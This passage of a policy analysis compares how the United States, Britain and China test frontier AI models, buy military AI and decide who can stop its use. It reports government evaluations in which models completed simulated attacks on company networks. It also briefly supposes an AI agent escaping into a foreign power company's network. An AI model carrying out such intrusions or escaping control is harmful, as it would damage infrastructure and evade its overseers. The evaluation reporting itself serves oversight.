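Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite could no longer measure its limits. A newer version of the model also completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the April version or GPT-5.5.

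The trend before Mythos doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving out any one model gives estimates of 4.1 to 5.0 months, and results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks, imply 4.2 months. But there were only six long tasks, and the simulated networks still had no defenders, so the results are better evidence of fast growth in hacking skill than of what would happen in a real attack.

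The institute also found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that an open model can manage tasks between a third and a bit over half as long as those a leading closed model can manage. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 lagged by eight months across all kinds of ability. Both officials who want to adopt models faster and those who worry about hostile use can cite the smaller gap.

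### Seventeen days without new models

The institute's dependence on goodwill became obvious on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

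It is reasonable for the United States to want to patch its own networks first, but waiting can make the British tests much less useful. A company may release the model soon after the American review ends, leaving no time to fix the problems the institute finds. British testers had also helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so the United States was giving up free expert help.

The administration reversed itself after 17 days, according to Telegraph reporting summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had already temporarily lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of the American export control, and neither episode required a decision by the British government.

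On October 12, the day after the Telegraph's report, the British government announced new defences in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It plans to extend two pilots in which frontier AI helped officials find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, though it did not break these down by severity. The NCSC and the institute are working out how to respond if AI agents cause a major incident, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers may also use a cybersecurity bill to have operators of essential services report serious AI incidents and near misses.

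Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but for now his instruction is only advice. An American company can ignore it, and if Britain banned the company's models in response, it would probably hurt its own hospitals and banks.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest building strengths that don't depend on early access. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, is already used abroad, including in the United States. They also want British firms to qualify as assessors of AI for critical infrastructure. That would give the country more people who can evaluate models, but it wouldn't guarantee them access to any.

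### What the Ministry of Defence buys and how it checks it

Britain's military leaders argue that AI offers a military advantage, much as the Pentagon's do. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) called for rapid adoption, and the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made AI and autonomy an immediate priority. The government promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027.

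The ministry's assurance rules are more specific than anything the Pentagon has published since Trump cancelled Biden's framework. The ministry issued them in November 2024 as JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI. Each major part of the defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams have to assess a system's ethical and safety risks, test it throughout its life and decide what role people will play in its decisions. Riskier systems need approval from more senior people, and the riskiest go to ministers.

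The directive has two weaknesses. The responsible officers are under pressure to approve the systems because they work for the organisations that want them. And a British team can't fully examine a closed American model without the supplier's help, whatever the directive requires.

The ministry has become more reliant on such suppliers. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir, and Google Cloud won a £400 million contract to host sensitive information in Britain. The ministry later gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition. Keeping data in British buildings protects it from some foreign interference, and a model installed there might keep running if Washington imposed another export control. But the ministry could lose access to updates, and models are improving so quickly that its own would soon be outdated.

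Parliament has criticised the ministry both for taking too little care with AI and for adopting it too slowly. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee found that the government hadn't lived up to its slogan of "ambitious, safe, responsible" military AI. The committee doubted that the ministry's procurement system suited AI, and it asked for a definition of autonomous weapons and a ban on AI in nuclear command. The government declined to adopt a definition. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee complained that the ministry talked about AI far more than it used it and lacked the skills, data and computing power to catch up. Both committees could be right, since an organisation that is bad at buying software will probably be slow to get it and poor at checking it.

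### The Five Eyes warning

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning, which the NSA published as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and transform both attack and defence within months.

The agencies then advise company boards and executives to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They admit that "these actions are not new". Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) calls the three-page statement light on details. The statement names no model and gives no test results, so readers can't check its forecast of "months", though the British institute's figures make the forecast plausible.

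Five of the six signatories work for signals intelligence agencies, and the sixth ran CISA. They urged companies to use AI for defence but wrote nothing about their own agencies' use of it for attack. They also made no commitment to share models with one another, although four of the five countries had just lost access to the strongest ones.

### What China's military is buying

Like the Pentagon, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants commercial technology. It publishes some of its purchase requests and contract awards, which give outsiders their best view of its demand for AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, a category that covers much more than language models. State-owned defence groups were among the biggest winners,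 but of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were companies or institutes outside the traditional defence industry.

Frontier-style models appear in newer documents. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year referred to DeepSeek's models and only one referred to models from Alibaba, its Chinese rival. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the assessments were any good.

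A tender that names DeepSeek doesn't show that the company sold anything to the army, because its models are open-weight and a military unit or contractor can use and retrain one without asking the company. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military, but the public documents don't settle whether it did. Chinese military researchers had earlier built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, even though Meta's terms forbade military use.

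The PLA also doesn't publish documents for its most sensitive purchases, and a contract award doesn't prove that soldiers ever used the product. Researchers can therefore show that parts of the PLA want these models, but not how many it uses, how well they work or what testing they go through.

### Chinese officials on risk and control

Chinese diplomats regularly stress the dangers of AI. In an August 2026 speech, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official quoted President Xi Jinping as wanting AI to be "always under human control" and compared development and security to the two wings of a bird. The official also celebrated a plan for a "smart economy and smart society by 2035". Remarks published by Fudan University repeat Xi's point and the bird comparison, and add that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure.

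Such statements also serve China's interests. In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi called for global cooperation on AI and objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). He was criticizing the United States for its limits on sharing technology. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws on official texts going back to 2023. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, so it has reason to read these texts hopefully.

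Private remarks may be better evidence of real concern. Some Chinese officials have quietly discussed forms of arms control for AI, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. In the same piece, Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said that China won't engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but seems more interested in AI, where it sees a gap that may favour the United States. A country that is behind has good reason to propose limits, whether or not it fears the technology. If Medeiros is right, China's interest could fade as its models catch up.

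Several Chinese bodies speak about AI risk. The foreign ministry has a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo. The Ministry of State Security warns about foreign models, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services for the public. The PLA, under the Central Military Commission, decides what to buy. Xi chairs the commission and leads the party, and other officials quote him on human control. Chinese officials may well disagree about AI as much as American officials do. But no Chinese official sues over a decision, writes an open letter to a minister or complains to a newspaper about a rival office, so the lack of visible conflict is poor evidence of agreement.

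### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

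Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments published lists of what they had agreed. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", a further exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same items in nearly the same words. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", a term it said both leaders had agreed to use, while the Chinese list still uses "AI".

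The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agent escaped into a Chinese power company's network and China took it for an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that no public statement specifies who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. The two militaries separately agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the published line about it doesn't mention AI.

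The leaders have agreed less in their remarks than in their lists. In September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) described an agreement on safety guardrails without specifying any.

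The next day, Bessent made the biggest claim, that both presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He said this in a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention any such agreement. It records only that Xi wanted the countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence.

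Bessent also described the agreement in two ways that would have different effects. He first said it covered "any" military decision, which might forbid a ship's defences from shooting down a missile automatically. Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, which would leave most drone strikes untouched. He didn't specify how much involvement would be enough. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

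By comparison, in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was narrower and easy to keep, but both governments put it in their written accounts, so each could cite it to the other. In February 2026, 35 countries, including Britain, endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, but the United States and China both declined.

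The officials holding talks on AI are also not the ones buying it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the military understanding, and the first AI dialogue took place during trade talks. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Days before the summit, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

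### Who tests, who buys and who can say no

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models before release | NSA and CAISI, if the developer agrees | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees and Washington doesn't object | Cyberspace Administration, for services offered to the public |
| Who buys for the military | Pentagon and intelligence agencies, from American companies | Ministry of Defence, often from American companies | PLA, from state and private Chinese suppliers |
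| Who can stop a public release | No one under the June testing order, but Commerce has used export controls | No one has a specific power over frontier models | Cyberspace Administration |
| Who can stop a military use | Defence secretary and the officials who authorise systems | Responsible officers and ministers | Central Military Commission, under rules that outsiders can't see |
| Whether a supplier can refuse | Yes, but Anthropic lost its Pentagon business | Yes, and Washington can also cut off supply | No public case, and open models need no consent |

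China has the only compulsory review of the three. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the Chinese public. The assessment mostly covers what a model writes, including whether it follows the party's political line, so a model that passes may still be good at hacking. The rules also exempt organisations that don't offer their models to the public, which leaves out military systems.

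American officials have less formal power but have used it aggressively. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, describes the administration dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration's September request also gave it influence over British testing. Britain has the most experienced public testers but the least say over whether a model is released. Its clearest power is to refuse a system for its own forces, and it has written down who should exercise that power.

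Suppliers are also freer to refuse their government in the United States than in China. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, published its reasons and won one of its two court cases. A Chinese developer would find it far harder to refuse, because China's intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The law may make little difference to a company like DeepSeek, which gave up control over who uses its models when it published them.
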